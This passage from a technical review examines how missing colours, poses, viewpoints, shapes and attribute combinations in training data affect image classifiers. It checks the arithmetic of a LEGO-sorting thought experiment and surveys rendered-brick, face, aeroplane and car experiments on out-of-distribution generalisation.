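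The inference treats the aspects, rather than the viewpoints, as equally likely. Without perspective, a viewer sees one face alone only by looking straight at it, and exactly two faces only from directions along a thin line. From almost every direction, three faces are visible. An online tutorial from the University of Edinburgh, also called *Aspect Graphs*, uses nodes only for views that persist after a small movement in any direction. By that definition, a cube without perspective has only the eight aspects that show three faces. The underside appears in four of them, so the missing face affects half the views from random directions. All 26 aspects meet the definition only when the viewer can come close enough for perspective to matter.

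On the conveyor belt, the camera always looks straight down at a brick in one of its few stable poses, so neither fraction applies. Tsotsos and Luo therefore switch to a second count. With three poses each, 1,130 shapes have 3,390 appearances, and losing one pose of each shape removes 1,130 of them, or a third. This fraction is close to 9 in 26 only by coincidence.

They then assume, generously, that the network copes with the missing pose for every shape that has similar relatives in the catalogue. By their rough count, 132 shapes have none, and they divide 132 by 1,130 to get an added error of 12%. But the network has been trained on those 132 shapes in their other two poses, and nothing in the argument suggests that it would fail on them in those poses. By their own assumptions, it fails on 132 of 3,390 appearances, or 3.9%. The count of 132 also seems to come from the catalogue of 520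 types, in which case the unusual shapes make up a quarter of the total and the added error is 8.5%. Without the generous assumption, the added error could be as high as 33%.

There is more reason to expect some failure with pose than with colour, because a picture of an upright brick does not show its underside. But the network can still use other cues, such as the outline. Without perspective, an object's outline from below is the mirror image of its outline from above, so a rectangular brick has the same outline either way up. A network that had learned to rely on outlines might recognise an upside-down brick, while one that had learned to count studs might not, and we cannot work out from geometry which of these a given network has learned. Pose also differs from colour in that nobody orders bricks by pose, so every label the sorter needs has had examples in training.

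### A missing shape

The last case removes a whole category of shape, such as the slopes, which have a slanted face. The bricks have no surface texture and cast little shadow, so Tsotsos and Luo treat the network's input as a line drawing. A classic method for interpreting line drawings labels each line as a convex edge, a concave edge or a boundary where one surface hides another. In *The complexity of recognizing polyhedral scenes* (1988), Kirousis and Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a drawing of straight lines shows a possible scene of flat-sided solids is NP-complete, so probably no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the drawings get larger. Tsotsos and Luo find it hard to believe that a network could learn to solve such a problem, and harder still that it could assemble an unseen category from parts it had learned.

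The theorem is about the worst drawings anyone could construct, and a drawing of a single brick is small. Tsotsos worked on more typical drawings with Parodi, Lancewicki and Vijh in 1998. According to VisionBib's *Shape from Line Drawings, Junction Labeling*, a page in an annotated bibliography, they estimated the difficulty empirically and found that in the median case the effort grows only in proportion to the size of the drawing. The sorter also only has to match each brick to a fixed list of shapes, not solve the general problem. Shvaytser and Kulkarni showed that recognising objects from a library can also be NP-complete, but that difficulty depends heavily on the number of models in the library, and LEGO's catalogue stays the same size while the sorter runs.

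More fundamentally, NP-completeness cannot explain why only the second network fails to recognise slopes. If it prevented a network from recognising them, it would also prevent the original network, which was trained on slopes and is supposed to make no more than 26 mistakes. The difference, as in the colour case, is that the second network has had no training picture labelled "slope" or labelled with any of the 106 types in that category.

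Tsotsos and Luo base their estimate on the smallest category, 22 types of large plate. They calculate 22 × 6 poses × 6 colours × 72 orientations as 9,504 pictures, or 0.65% of the domain. The product is actually 57,024, and they get 9,504 only by leaving out one of the sixes. They also use six poses here after assuming three at the start. Three poses give 28,512 pictures, or 1.9% of the domain. For slopes, the example they discuss, the same calculation gives 137,376 pictures, or 9.4%. If the catalogue of 520 types were the whole domain, slopes would be 20% of it.

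### The estimates after correction

The corrected counts give the largest error each gap could add. They also give the accuracy a network would need inside the gap to stay within its 26 mistakes, assuming it makes none elsewhere.

| Value left out | Pictures in the gap | Published estimate | Largest possible added error | Accuracy needed inside the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | 244,800 | 16.7% or none | 16.7% | 99.989% |
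| One stud count | about 27,200 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 99.90% |
| One orientation in the plane | 20,400 | none | 1.4% | 99.87% |
| One pose | 489,600 | 12% | 33.3% | 99.995% |
| One shape category (large plates) | 28,512 | 0.65% | 1.9% | 99.91% |

The paper's main practical point still holds. Even the smallest gap contains nearly 800 times as many pictures as the sorter is allowed to get wrong. A network that handled 99% of an unfamiliar colour or pose correctly would be impressive, but it would still miss the tolerance by a wide margin. This conclusion depends on the tolerance being very strict, but not on any theory of colour or complexity.

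The division between primary and other colours is unsound. The five gaps also cannot be ranked by their published errors, because Tsotsos and Luo used a worst case for size, a favourable case for pose and the smallest available category for shape. Shape therefore looks the least harmful of the four gaps they give an error for, although leaving out slopes could do about five times as much damage as leaving out a stud count.

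The paper calls it indisputable that at least a few gaps cannot be "generalized away", but the five cases do not establish this. For colour, size and shape, the strongest reason to expect failure is an untrained label, and that depends on how the designer has set up the outputs. For pose, the paper later accepts that a network would probably fill in some of what is missing, and calls how well it would do so an empirical question.

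The counts also weight all pictures equally, though LEGO presumably makes far more of some pieces than of others. If the 132 unusual shapes were only 1% of the bricks on the belt, failing on them in one pose out of three would add an error of about 0.3%, not 3.9% or 8.5%. A company could correct for this with its own production figures.

The same method also works for missing combinations, which Tsotsos and Luo mention but do not estimate. If the training set lacked only yellow slopes, the gap would contain 106 × 3 × 72 = 22,896 pictures, or 1.6% of the domain. The network would have learned "yellow" from other shapes and "slope" from other colours, so it would have no untrained labels. The accuracy needed inside the gap would be almost the same, 99.88%, but there would be much more reason to think the network could reach it.

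Someone planning a dataset can do all of this arithmetic in an afternoon, before anyone trains a network. Tsotsos and Luo recommend it as a quick first step for that reason, though they grant that experiments may be the best way to confirm what a network does. The 2025 paper, *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance*, repeats the five cases with the same figures and adds experiments on computer-rendered bricks. Those experiments measure error rates inside several gaps, but the task is somewhat different, because the networks have to name the brick's model rather than its colour, even when colour is the attribute with missing values.

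## Experiments that withhold one value of an attribute

Researchers can measure the size of a gap by counting pictures, but they need a trained network to measure how often it makes errors on pictures that fall in the gap. Many researchers who withhold values to measure this error rate use computer-generated pictures, because software can produce every combination of attributes and record each setting exactly.

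### Rendered bricks

For *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance*, Bahman Rouhani and John Tsotsos began with 1,076 parts from LDraw, a public library of digital LEGO models. Many parts looked almost the same, so they grouped similar ones and kept one from each group, leaving 837. They rendered these in 21 colours and three poses (upright, upside down and lying on one side), from 81 camera directions. The camera started level with the brick, facing one side, and moved in ten-degree steps up to 80 degrees around it and up to 80 degrees upwards. The published total is 4,266,108 pictures.

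The tests probably used slightly fewer. In the pose, colour and shape tests, the training, control and held-out sets total 3,980,337 pictures, three fewer than 819 models in 20 colours would give. The difference hardly affects the results, but it helps identify which colours were missing.

Rouhani and Tsotsos tested how well three networks could name the model of the brick. For each attribute, they removed the pictures with some values and set aside a tenth of the remaining pictures as a control set. Two of the networks, the older VGG16 and the more recent YOLOv8, are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture. The third is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and learns how to combine information from them. Each cell of the table gives the held-out accuracy, then the control accuracy, both in per cent.

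| Attribute with missing values | VGG16 | YOLOv8 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 8 / 90 | 4 / 64 | 3 / 89 |
| Colour | 33 / 82 | 20 / 62 | 2 / 58 |
| Shape | 68 / 80 | 63 / 77 | 77 / 87 |
| Size | 97 / 97 | 78 / 92 | 55 / 92 |
| Orientation | 79 / 73 | 80 / 70 | 97 / 92 |

Random guessing among the 819 models would be correct about 0.1% of the time. In the pose, colour and orientation tests, every brick model appeared in training, so the networks had a trained output for every answer. These tests therefore avoid the problem of untrained labels, which was the strongest reason to expect failure in several cases of the thought experiment. They also don't test the thought experiment's claim about primary colours, because no network had to report a colour.

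The shape and size tests measure something different, because the withheld values were themselves classes the network had to predict. The shape test at first left out some brick models entirely. Rouhani and Tsotsos give the share as 10%, but the set sizes fit 163 models out of 819, or 20%. The size test used a separate collection of 21 rectangular bricks, from 3 by 3 studs to 8 by 8, and left out four of them. In both tests, they first trained the network without these classes and then fine-tuned it, continuing its training with the missing classes included. The network had therefore seen examples of every class before it was tested, so the shape result doesn't show what happens when a shape never appears in training. VGG16 scored 68% on the brick models added late and 80% on the others, which suggests that the late start put it at a disadvantage.

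Each figure in the table comes from a single split of the data, and the paper gives no range over repeated runs. Rouhani and Tsotsos may also have stopped training some of the networks too early. They ended training after 1,000 batches of 32 pictures without improvement, which is about 1.5% of one pass through the colour training set. In the colour test, the vision transformer finished with 59% accuracy on its own training pictures. Differences of five or ten points in the table could therefore be accidents of training, but a fall from 89% to 3% is too large to explain that way.

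### Views between the trained ones

In the rendered test, "orientation" means the direction of the camera, so changing it rotates the brick in depth, whereas in the thought experiment it meant turning the brick on the conveyor belt, an in-plane rotation. Rouhani and Tsotsos used only upright bricks and withheld the nine directions in the middle of the nine-by-nine grid, where each angle is 30, 40 or 50 degrees. Even the central direction had training views 20 degrees away on each side. On a plain rectangular brick, those training views show the same three faces as the withheld views.

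Rouhani and Tsotsos's table shows that all three networks did better on the withheld views than on the control views, though they write the opposite in their discussion. The gap in the training data is unlikely to have helped. The withheld views were probably easier, because the control set includes views from level with the brick, which show only one or two faces. A cleaner comparison would test a second network, trained on all 81 directions, on the same nine. Still, a network that scores 97% on views missing from its training data can't have lost much accuracy because of the gap.

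Rotation in depth is therefore not always harmful. Whether the withheld views lie between trained ones seems to matter more. Rouhani and Tsotsos withheld directions from the middle of the grid for that reason, and they mention that the networks did worse when the missing directions were at its edge, though they give no figures.

Interpolation can fail as well. In a repeat of the test on the 21 rectangular bricks with YOLOv8, control accuracy was 99% and held-out accuracy was 66%, a difference of 33 points (the paper reports 23). The paper's explanation is that the varied collection contains sloping and curved parts, so an angle missing from one model's pictures turns up in another's, whereas rectangular bricks have only right angles. Another possible explanation is that rectangular bricks differ only in their proportions, which change in a picture with the camera angle. A 6 by 8 brick seen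 from one direction can have nearly the same outline as a 7 by 8 brick seen from another, so a network that doesn't count studs could easily confuse them at an unfamiliar angle. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict the drop.

The largest workable gap between trained views depends on the network. Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017), in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, generated pictures of 30 artificial people from a statistical model of the human face, built from 3D scans. They varied the yaw, the angle by which a head turns left or right, from −90 degrees (one profile) to 90 (the other). They then trained two convolutional networks from scratch to tell the 30 people apart. One was VGG-16, which Rouhani and Tsotsos also used, and the other was AlexNet, an older and shallower design.

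When trained only on pictures of faces at −45 and 45 degrees, both networks had trouble with frontal faces, although VGG-16 recognised more than twice as many as AlexNet. Kortylewski and colleagues then added frontal pictures to the training set, which narrowed the gap between trained views from 90 degrees to 45. VGG-16 now recognised every face between −45 and 45 degrees, but AlexNet still made many mistakes between the three trained angles. The same comparison on photographs of 30 real people from the Multi-PIE collection gave a very similar pattern.

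### Views beyond the trained ones

Kortylewski and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-16 on faces at yaws from −45 to 45 degrees and tested them on the full range. Both networks did much worse at the angles missing from training. AlexNet recognised 77.6% of all test faces and VGG-16 85.9%, but about half the test faces were at trained angles. If the networks recognised all of those, they recognised roughly 55% and 72% of the rest. Training on yaws from −90 to 0 degrees gave totals of 81.8% and 86.9%, or about 64% and 74% at the missing angles by the same reasoning. Random guessing would give 3%, so the networks kept a good part of their ability at the missing angles, though their accuracy fell as the head turned further from the trained range.

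Mirrored copies of the training pictures would have come close to filling the gap left by the second restriction. Faces are nearly symmetrical and the light came from the front, so a head turned to the right looks much like the mirror image of one turned to the left. The networks weren't trained on mirrored copies, and evidently didn't learn the symmetry from faces that all turned the same way.

In a further test, half of the 30 people appeared in the training set only at yaws from −90 to 0 and the other half only at yaws from 0 to 90, so the set covered every angle but each person was missing half the range. The network recognised people at their missing angles only slightly better than when those angles were missing for everybody. Strong penalties on large weights, intended to discourage memorising, made little difference.

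Bricks lying on their side were much harder still. The training set contained upright and upside-down bricks, and the three networks named only 3% to 8% of the sideways ones correctly, with VGG16 doing best. These results are far worse than in the thought experiment, which assumed that a network would recognise most shapes in a missing pose.

A picture of a brick on its side shows three faces, each of which also appears in either the upright or the upside-down pictures, so unseen surfaces don't fully explain the failure. The new elements are the combination of those faces and the studs pointing sideways. Many bricks also have matching left and right halves. For these, mirroring a training picture and rotating it by roughly 90 degrees would come close to the sideways view, apart from the lighting. Part of what the networks failed on was therefore in-plane rotation, the kind of change assumed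 to be harmless in the thought experiment.

Rouhani and Tsotsos argue that manipulating existing pictures can't supply a missing pose. This is true when a face of the object appears nowhere in the training set, but in their dataset, mirrored and rotated copies might have removed a good part of the performance loss. They don't report trying this, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the turned image and how much from the unfamiliar combination of faces.

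### Missing colours

The colour results are the most surprising in the table. VGG16 fell from 82% to 33%, and the vision transformer from 58% to 2%, even though colour was irrelevant to the answer. Every brick model came in every colour, so associating the two would not have helped a network. The failure therefore can't be explained by the simplicity bias that makes a network rely on colour when colour predicts the label.

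It isn't entirely clear which colours were missing. Rouhani and Tsotsos describe hue as an angle from 0 to 2π, with red at 0, yellow at about 1.05, green at 2.09, cyan at 3.14, blue at 4.19 and magenta at 5.24. They state that the training set had hues between 1.4 and 2.5. Their list has three shades of each of these six hues, plus grey, black and white, so only the three greens fall in that range. Three colours out of 20 would be 15% of the pictures, but the training and control sets together hold 60%, or twelve colours.

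The numbers would fit if the upper limit was somewhere above 5.24 instead of 2.5. The training colours would then be green, cyan, blue and magenta, in three shades each. The eight missing colours would be the reds and yellows, along with grey and black, which have no hue but which software usually gives a hue of 0. This also agrees with the paper's remark that the held-out colours were mostly close to red.

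If that reading is correct, the training data lacked more than particular colours. In all twelve training colours, the camera's blue value is at least as high as its red value, whereas in every red and yellow it is lower. The networks would therefore have had to extrapolate to a balance of red and blue light that no brick in training had, even though hue is circular and has no endpoint to extrapolate beyond.

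A network's first layer combines the red, green and blue values of neighbouring pixels, using weights learned in training. A filter that finds the edges of a brick mainly from differences in blue light would work well on blue, cyan and magenta bricks. It would miss the edges of a yellow brick, which reflects so little blue light that those differences almost vanish. Rouhani and Tsotsos give a broadly similar explanation, that convolutional networks are sensitive to which colour channel carries the information. However, the vision transformer did worst of all, and it isn't a convolutional network.

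These networks evidently didn't reduce their pictures to anything like the line drawings in the thought experiment. A company could lose the ability to sort bricks by shape because of a gap in the colours in its training data.

Results on photographs are less clear-cut. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on pictures of flowers from 102 classes. Its accuracy dropped drastically as they gradually changed the hue of the test pictures. But colour helps identify a flower. Monkshood is a characteristic purple-blue, so a network that fails to recognise an orange one may be using colour sensibly. Unlike the brick test, the flower test therefore mixes a failure to generalise with a reasonable use of the training data.

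*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) tested networks on several photograph collections with natural colour variation. An ordinary 44-layer network did about as well as networks designed to handle colour changes, except at distinguishing car models and pet breeds, where it did worse. Colours in such collections vary from picture to picture, so the training set rarely lacks a whole range of them. Accuracy seems to fall first on tasks that require fine distinctions between similar classes, such as naming one brick among 819.

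### Missing light directions

Networks generalised far better to missing directions of light. Kortylewski and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-16 on frontal faces lit from one side and tested them on faces lit from either side. AlexNet recognised 95.6% of all faces and VGG-16 93.7%. Even if they made no errors on the trained side, they recognised around 90% of the faces lit from the other. AlexNet also did well when the head turned through the full range of yaws, although none of its training images, at any yaw, were lit from the second side.

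The rendered faces had no hard shadows, such as the one a nose casts on a cheek, and this might have made the task too easy. But AlexNet also coped well with missing light directions in the Multi-PIE photographs, which show real faces under real lamps. Kortylewski and colleagues regard their tests on photographs as a proof of concept because they included only 30 people. They suggest that the networks relied on edges and other local changes in brightness, which the direction of light affects less than a turn of the head does.

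That explanation can't be complete, because changing a brick's colour also leaves its edges where they were. Moving a white lamp makes the red, green and blue values at a point rise or fall together, whereas changing the colour alters the balance between them. A filter that depends on one channel would therefore be disrupted much less by moving the lamp. Some of the contrast between the two results may also come from the tasks, since separating 30 people is easier than separating 819 bricks.

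### Estimating the missing value itself

In the brick and face tests, the missing value was a distraction from the answer. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, made it part of the answer. Their networks had to estimate every attribute of a picture as a number, such as the size, position and colour of an object. They trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, on four collections of pictures:

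- dSprites has flat black-and-white shapes
- Shapes3D has simple objects in a coloured room
- CelebGlow has artificial faces that vary in age, smile and hair colour
- MPI3D has photographs of objects on the end of a robot arm

In the interpolation test, Schott and colleagues withheld values at intervals along each attribute, and in the extrapolation test they withheld the highest values. For comparison, they also split the pictures at random. About 30% of the pictures were in the training set each time. They scored the estimates by R², which is 100% for perfect estimates and 0% for estimates no better than always giving the average. These are the scores of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, without earlier training on other pictures:

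| Collection | Random split | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 92.7% | 82.1% | 56.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 98.8% | 62.8% |
| CelebGlow | 99.3% | 89.3% | 48.6% |
| MPI3D | 100.0% | 29.4% | 22.0% |

Extrapolation was harder than interpolation in every collection, but results differed just as much between collections. Interpolation almost succeeded on Shapes3D and mostly failed on MPI3D. Rendered versions of the MPI3D scenes gave similar results, so the use of real photographs wasn't the reason. Schott and colleagues point out that the floor, walls and object in Shapes3D are always in much the same place, so a network can read a colour from a fixed spot, whereas in MPI3D it first has to find the tip of the robot arm.

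The width of the gaps probably contributed too. Shapes3D has 15 camera angles, and the interpolation test removed three of them, each with trained angles on both sides. MPI3D has only three camera heights, so a network trained without the middle one has to interpolate between the two extremes.

Further tests withheld a value of one attribute at a time. The networks then misjudged that attribute but usually estimated the others almost as well as with a random split, although the results varied more. A network trained on small hearts might underestimate the size of a large one but still locate it correctly. Restricting camera height in MPI3D was one of the more damaging changes, because camera height affects where everything appears in the picture.

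When the networks extrapolated, nearly all their estimates were closer to the training average than the true values were, and different designs made similar errors. These errors resemble the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found rather than straight-line continuation, since an object further to the right than any in training doesn't produce larger pixel values. A network that estimates a distance or an age in this way will err in a predictable direction, but its answers will look ordinary because they fall within the range of the training data.

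Training on more varied images did not reliably improve extrapolation. Adding blur, noise and small distortions to the training images did not raise the average extrapolation score. Pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k, a large set of photographs, raised its extrapolation score on the MPI3D photographs from 22% to 54%, but its score on a rendered version of the same scenes fell from 15% to 11%.

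The accurate estimates of the other attributes seem to conflict with the brick experiments, where an unfamiliar colour ruined the network's ability to name the shape. Differences between the tasks may explain this. MPI3D has six shapes and Shapes3D has four, so a rough outline is enough to tell them apart, while many of the 819 bricks differ only in details. Schott and colleagues also withheld less of the colour range (two of ten colours in Shapes3D and one of six in MPI3D). An unfamiliar colour may weaken the signal from edges by a similar amount in both cases but substantially reduce accuracy only where the network needs fine detail.

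### Values that are rare instead of missing

Including a few examples of a value can prevent most of the errors caused by withholding it. Kortylewski and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet on the same number of faces. One training set had equally many pictures at every yaw. In the other, most faces were close to frontal, with frequency falling off along a bell curve. The copy trained on the uniform set recognised 99.98% of test faces over the full range, and the other recognised 99.23%. For VGG-16, the figures were 99.44% and 98.97%. Nearly all of the extra errors were on faces in or near profile. AlexNet's accuracy had been 77.6% when the training set left out every face beyond 45 degrees.

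It is unclear how rare the profiles were, because the paper gives the spread of the curve as 7 without a unit. If the unit were degrees, the training set would have had practically no profiles, and the high scores would be hard to reconcile with the results for missing angles. If the unit is the 5.6-degree yaw step used in testing, the spread is about 39 degrees and full profiles were roughly a fourteenth as common as frontal views, which would be a mild shortage.

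An overall accuracy of 99.23% can also hide a problem. AlexNet's error rate rose almost fortyfold, from 0.02% to 0.77%, and most of the additional errors were on one group of pictures. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for an application that has to recognise people in profile.

Rarity does more harm when the whole training set is small. Lengyel and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue and trained networks to identify both the digit and its colour, a task with 30 classes. They spread 1,514 training pictures very unevenly across the classes, with about 50 per class on average, so a digit might be common in red and scarce in blue. On a test set with the same number of pictures in each class, an ordinary convolutional network got 71.6% right. A network of about the same size, designed to reuse what it learns about shape across all colours, got 91.4%, and its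 advantage was greatest for the scarcest classes.

Both networks trained on the same pictures, so the pictures contained enough information for at least 91% accuracy. The ordinary network scored 20 points lower because it didn't carry over enough of what it learned about a digit in one colour to the same digit in another. Lengyel and colleagues also gave the scarce classes more weight in training, but this made no significant difference, which is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's findings on importance weights in large networks.

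Rouhani and Tsotsos didn't test rare values, but they expect that a few samples of an attribute's missing value would reduce the error by an unpredictable amount. That seems fair, since scarce examples were almost enough in some of the face and digit results and far from enough in others. The number needed probably depends on how similar the classes are and how much of what the network learns from other examples carries over.

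Withholding values of the same attribute did little harm in some experiments and great harm in others. With viewpoint, networks showed no visible loss for camera directions within 20 degrees of trained ones, but failed almost completely on bricks turned on their side. Missing light directions did little harm to face recognition. A missing range of colours did great harm to the naming of bricks, where the classes were many and similar, but much less to estimates of other attributes in simple scenes. Networks were most likely to fail when the missing values lay far from the trained ones or outside their range, and when the answer depended on fine detail. Most of the networks were of moderate size and learned only from pictures of single objects or faces. Only the face experiments compared gaps of different widths between trained views (45 and 90 degrees), so the width at which accuracy starts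 to fall is still unknown for the other attributes.

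## Experiments that withhold combinations of attributes

The brick and face experiments mostly removed whole values. Other researchers have kept every value in the training set and removed only some pairings. They draw a grid with one attribute along each side and leave some cells out of training.

### Car models and viewpoints

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, built grids of attribute combinations from several image datasets. Their main dataset has 15,000 rendered street scenes showing five car models. The camera's direction ranges over 90 degrees, from the front of the car to its side. They divided this range into five 18-degree bins, which gives 25 pairs of model and viewpoint. The cars also vary in colour, distance and lighting, and other objects sometimes hide part of them.

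They set aside five pairs for testing, with each model and each viewpoint appearing in exactly one of them, and built training sets from the other 20. Every training set had 3,400 pictures, so a set with ten pairs had 340 pictures per pair and a set with all 20 had 170. They trained the networks from random weights to identify both the model and the viewpoint.

As the number of pairs in the training set grew, the networks became much better at the missing pairs but somewhat worse at new pictures of the pairs they had trained on. The same happened with photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions, and with handwritten digits in nine positions or nine sizes.

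Accuracy on familiar pairs may fall partly because the test becomes harder as the number of pairs in training grows. With ten pairs, each viewpoint occurs with only two of the five models, so a network that has recognised the viewpoint can rule out the other three. With 20 pairs, it can rule out only one. This shortcut raises accuracy on familiar pairs but gives the wrong answer for every missing pair. The drop also depends on keeping the number of pictures fixed. A developer who added pictures of new pairs, instead of replacing old pictures, might avoid some of it.

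Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) used the same design in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*. They trained ResNet-18 to name objects in four collections, withholding some positions, orientations or kinds of lighting for each object. When the training set covered 20% to 40% of the object-condition pairs, accuracy on the missing pairs was 20 to 70 points below control accuracy (a caption in the paper gives 40 to almost 80). With about half the pairs, the difference was 10 to 50 points. With 80% to 90%, it was still more than 10 points in two collections, one of rendered cars in ten orientations and one of household goods under five kinds of lighting.

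The lighting result is worse than the one for faces, where a missing light direction hardly mattered, though the household goods had only 800 training pictures. Sakai and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring accuracy on the withheld pairs in a trial run. A developer with no pictures of those pairs couldn't do that, and might see larger drops in accuracy.

Covering more pairs also makes the training set more likely to include a viewpoint close to the missing one. To test whether this explained the improvement, Madan and colleagues added pairs in order of distance, starting with the viewpoints next to the missing ones. Held-out accuracy still rose as more distant viewpoints took up a growing share of the pictures. Boix, Madan and colleagues (2022) say in a video about the paper that dissimilar but diverse pictures work better than similar pictures with less diversity.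 The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that adding distant viewpoints helps. It doesn't show that they can replace close ones, because the larger training sets still included the closest viewpoints.

Networks trained on more pairs of car and viewpoint were also better at naming cars seen from behind and to one side, a viewpoint absent from their training data.

### One network or two

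Madan and colleagues compared two ways of identifying a car's model and viewpoint. One was a shared network that computes a single set of features and predicts both from it. The other was two separate networks, one for each task. On pairs of model and viewpoint that appeared in training, the shared network did as well as the separate ones or slightly better, in line with earlier research on related tasks. On pairs missing from training, the separate networks did much better, and this held for all five convolutional designs tested.

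A slimmed-down pair of separate networks still did much better than a widened shared network with eight times as many neurons, so the advantage of using two networks doesn't come from their extra neurons. When the two tasks shared only the early layers, accuracy on held-out combinations fell gradually as the number of shared layers grew.

On an ordinary test set, the shared network would have done as well as the other design or slightly better, so developers might have chosen it even though it was much worse on pairs missing from the training data.

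ResNet-18 also has a pooling step near the end that averages each feature over the whole picture, so the result depends less on where the digit is. When Madan and colleagues removed this step, accuracy at naming digits in missing positions dropped to the baseline. The network's earlier success had therefore depended on an assumption in its design, that a digit looks the same wherever it appears, and the training pictures alone had not been enough to teach it this.

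### What individual neurons respond to

To explain these results, Madan and colleagues measured how neurons near the end of the network responded to each pair. They scaled each neuron's average responses to run from 0 to 1 and calculated three scores. For a neuron that responds to car models, they are:

- selectivity = (p − r) / (p + r), where p is the average response to the neuron's preferred model and r is the average response to the others
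- invariance = 1 − (highest response − lowest response), comparing responses to the preferred model across viewpoints
- specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

A neuron that responds mainly to viewpoint gets the same scores with the two attributes swapped. The two made-up neurons below show why selectivity isn't enough. Both respond more strongly to the Ford Thunderbird than to the Mitsubishi Lancer, two car models from the paper's example.

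| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird, front | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thunderbird, side | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Lancer, front | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Lancer, side | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Selectivity | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Invariance | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Specialisation | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Neuron B never responds to a Lancer, so its selectivity is perfect, but it is no use for recognising a Thunderbird from the side. Neuron A responds to the Thunderbird from both directions. Even if training omitted the Thunderbird's side view, a final layer that relied on neuron A could still identify the car.

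The typical specialisation score rose as the training set covered more pairs, and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Most of the difference was in invariance. Madan and colleagues suggest that a shared network has to keep information about both attributes in the same features, which makes it harder for any neuron to ignore one of them.

This evidence is correlational. Sakai and colleagues found a similarly strong correlation, 0.89, between held-out accuracy and a score calculated in nearly the same way. They then altered the training procedure in three ways and compared the results with ordinary training. Held-out accuracy improved in 23 of the 26 cases where the score rose, but also in six of the ten where it didn't. Specialised neurons probably account for part of the improvement, though networks can evidently improve without a higher score.

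### Aeroplanes seen from all sides or from few

The rendered cars covered only a quarter turn, but Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) tested every orientation in three dimensions in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They rendered 50 aeroplanes and trained networks to tell them apart. Between 10 and 40 of the aeroplanes appeared in training at all orientations. The rest turned fully around one axis but no more than about 14 degrees either way around the other two, so the networks saw them in less than 1% of possible orientations. Each training set had 200,000 pictures, or 4,000 per aeroplane.

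If the networks had learned to combine any aeroplane with any orientation, they would have recognised the partially seen aeroplanes from everywhere. They recovered only three kinds of missing view:

- orientations a small turn away from one in the training set
- in-plane rotations of views in the training set
- views with almost the same silhouette as one in the training set (networks that had seen an aeroplane only from the front could recognise it from behind)

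At the other orientations, accuracy was at or below the 2% expected from guessing. This is probably because every training picture at those orientations showed one of the fully seen aeroplanes. The networks could therefore have learned never to answer with any of the other aeroplanes at those orientations, much as a network trained without yellow bricks learns never to answer "yellow".

Cooper and colleagues wrote a formula that scores each orientation by how closely it matches one of the three kinds of view. The scores correlated with the networks' accuracy at above 0.8 in every condition. Because they fitted the formula to those same accuracies, the correlation shows that the three kinds of view describe the pattern well, but it doesn't show that the formula could predict the results of a new experiment.

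Increasing the number of fully seen aeroplanes raised accuracy at the missing orientations, mainly for in-plane rotations. Results were similar for cars, asymmetrical block figures and other network designs, including a vision transformer. Adding fully seen aeroplanes helped even when the partially seen objects were block figures. Pretraining on ImageNet made no meaningful difference.

The proposed mechanism depends on features that different objects share. Suppose several aeroplanes have similar tails. A network trained on images of some of them at all orientations can develop neurons that respond to such a tail at any orientation. These neurons also respond to the tail of an aeroplane that appeared in training at only some orientations, even when it is shown at a new one.

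To test this, Cooper and colleagues measured how similar each neuron's response was at familiar and missing orientations. Networks whose neurons responded more consistently to the fully seen aeroplanes also responded more consistently to the partially seen ones, and greater consistency was associated with higher accuracy. This too is a correlation, but it fits the proposed mechanism.

The measurements also suggest why the networks failed at some angles. At those angles, neurons responded less consistently even to the aeroplanes that the networks had seen from every angle in training and recognised almost perfectly. The networks apparently used different neurons to recognise these aeroplanes at different angles. This works when the training set includes each angle, but what the networks learn doesn't transfer to an aeroplane whose training images lack those angles. Cooper and colleagues speculate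 that the cause is self-occlusion, where one part of an object hides another.

These results help explain why networks did so badly on bricks lying on their side, since that view differed from the training views by more than an in-plane rotation. They also support the idea that rotated copies of the pictures would have helped. When Cooper and colleagues randomly rotated all the training pictures within the image plane, accuracy became high at the kinds of orientation that networks had already partly generalised to.

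### How many pairs a network needs

Uselis and colleagues varied the number of values each attribute could take and the number of pairs of values in the training set. In their smallest experiments, each attribute had three values, and the training set covered six of the nine possible pairs. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch was nearly perfect on pairs it had seen in training. On coloured digits, its accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78% for the missing pairs.

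That leaves roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. Each colour had appeared with only two of the digits, so the network may have used the colour to rule out the third. As with the aeroplanes, the network seems to have learned something false about the missing cases from the gap in its training data.

Performance fell more for some attributes than for others. In each collection of pictures, it stayed fairly good for at least one attribute, with losses ranging from 3% for the orientation of abstract shapes to 17% for the colour of objects in Shapes3D. An average over both attributes can therefore hide the fact that a network is reliable on one and nearly useless on the other.

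Larger grids with more of the pairs in training gave much better results. The table shows accuracy on missing pairs, averaged over the two attributes:

| Grid | Pairs in training | Training pictures | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits × 10 colours | 40% | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 10 digits × 10 colours | 80% | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
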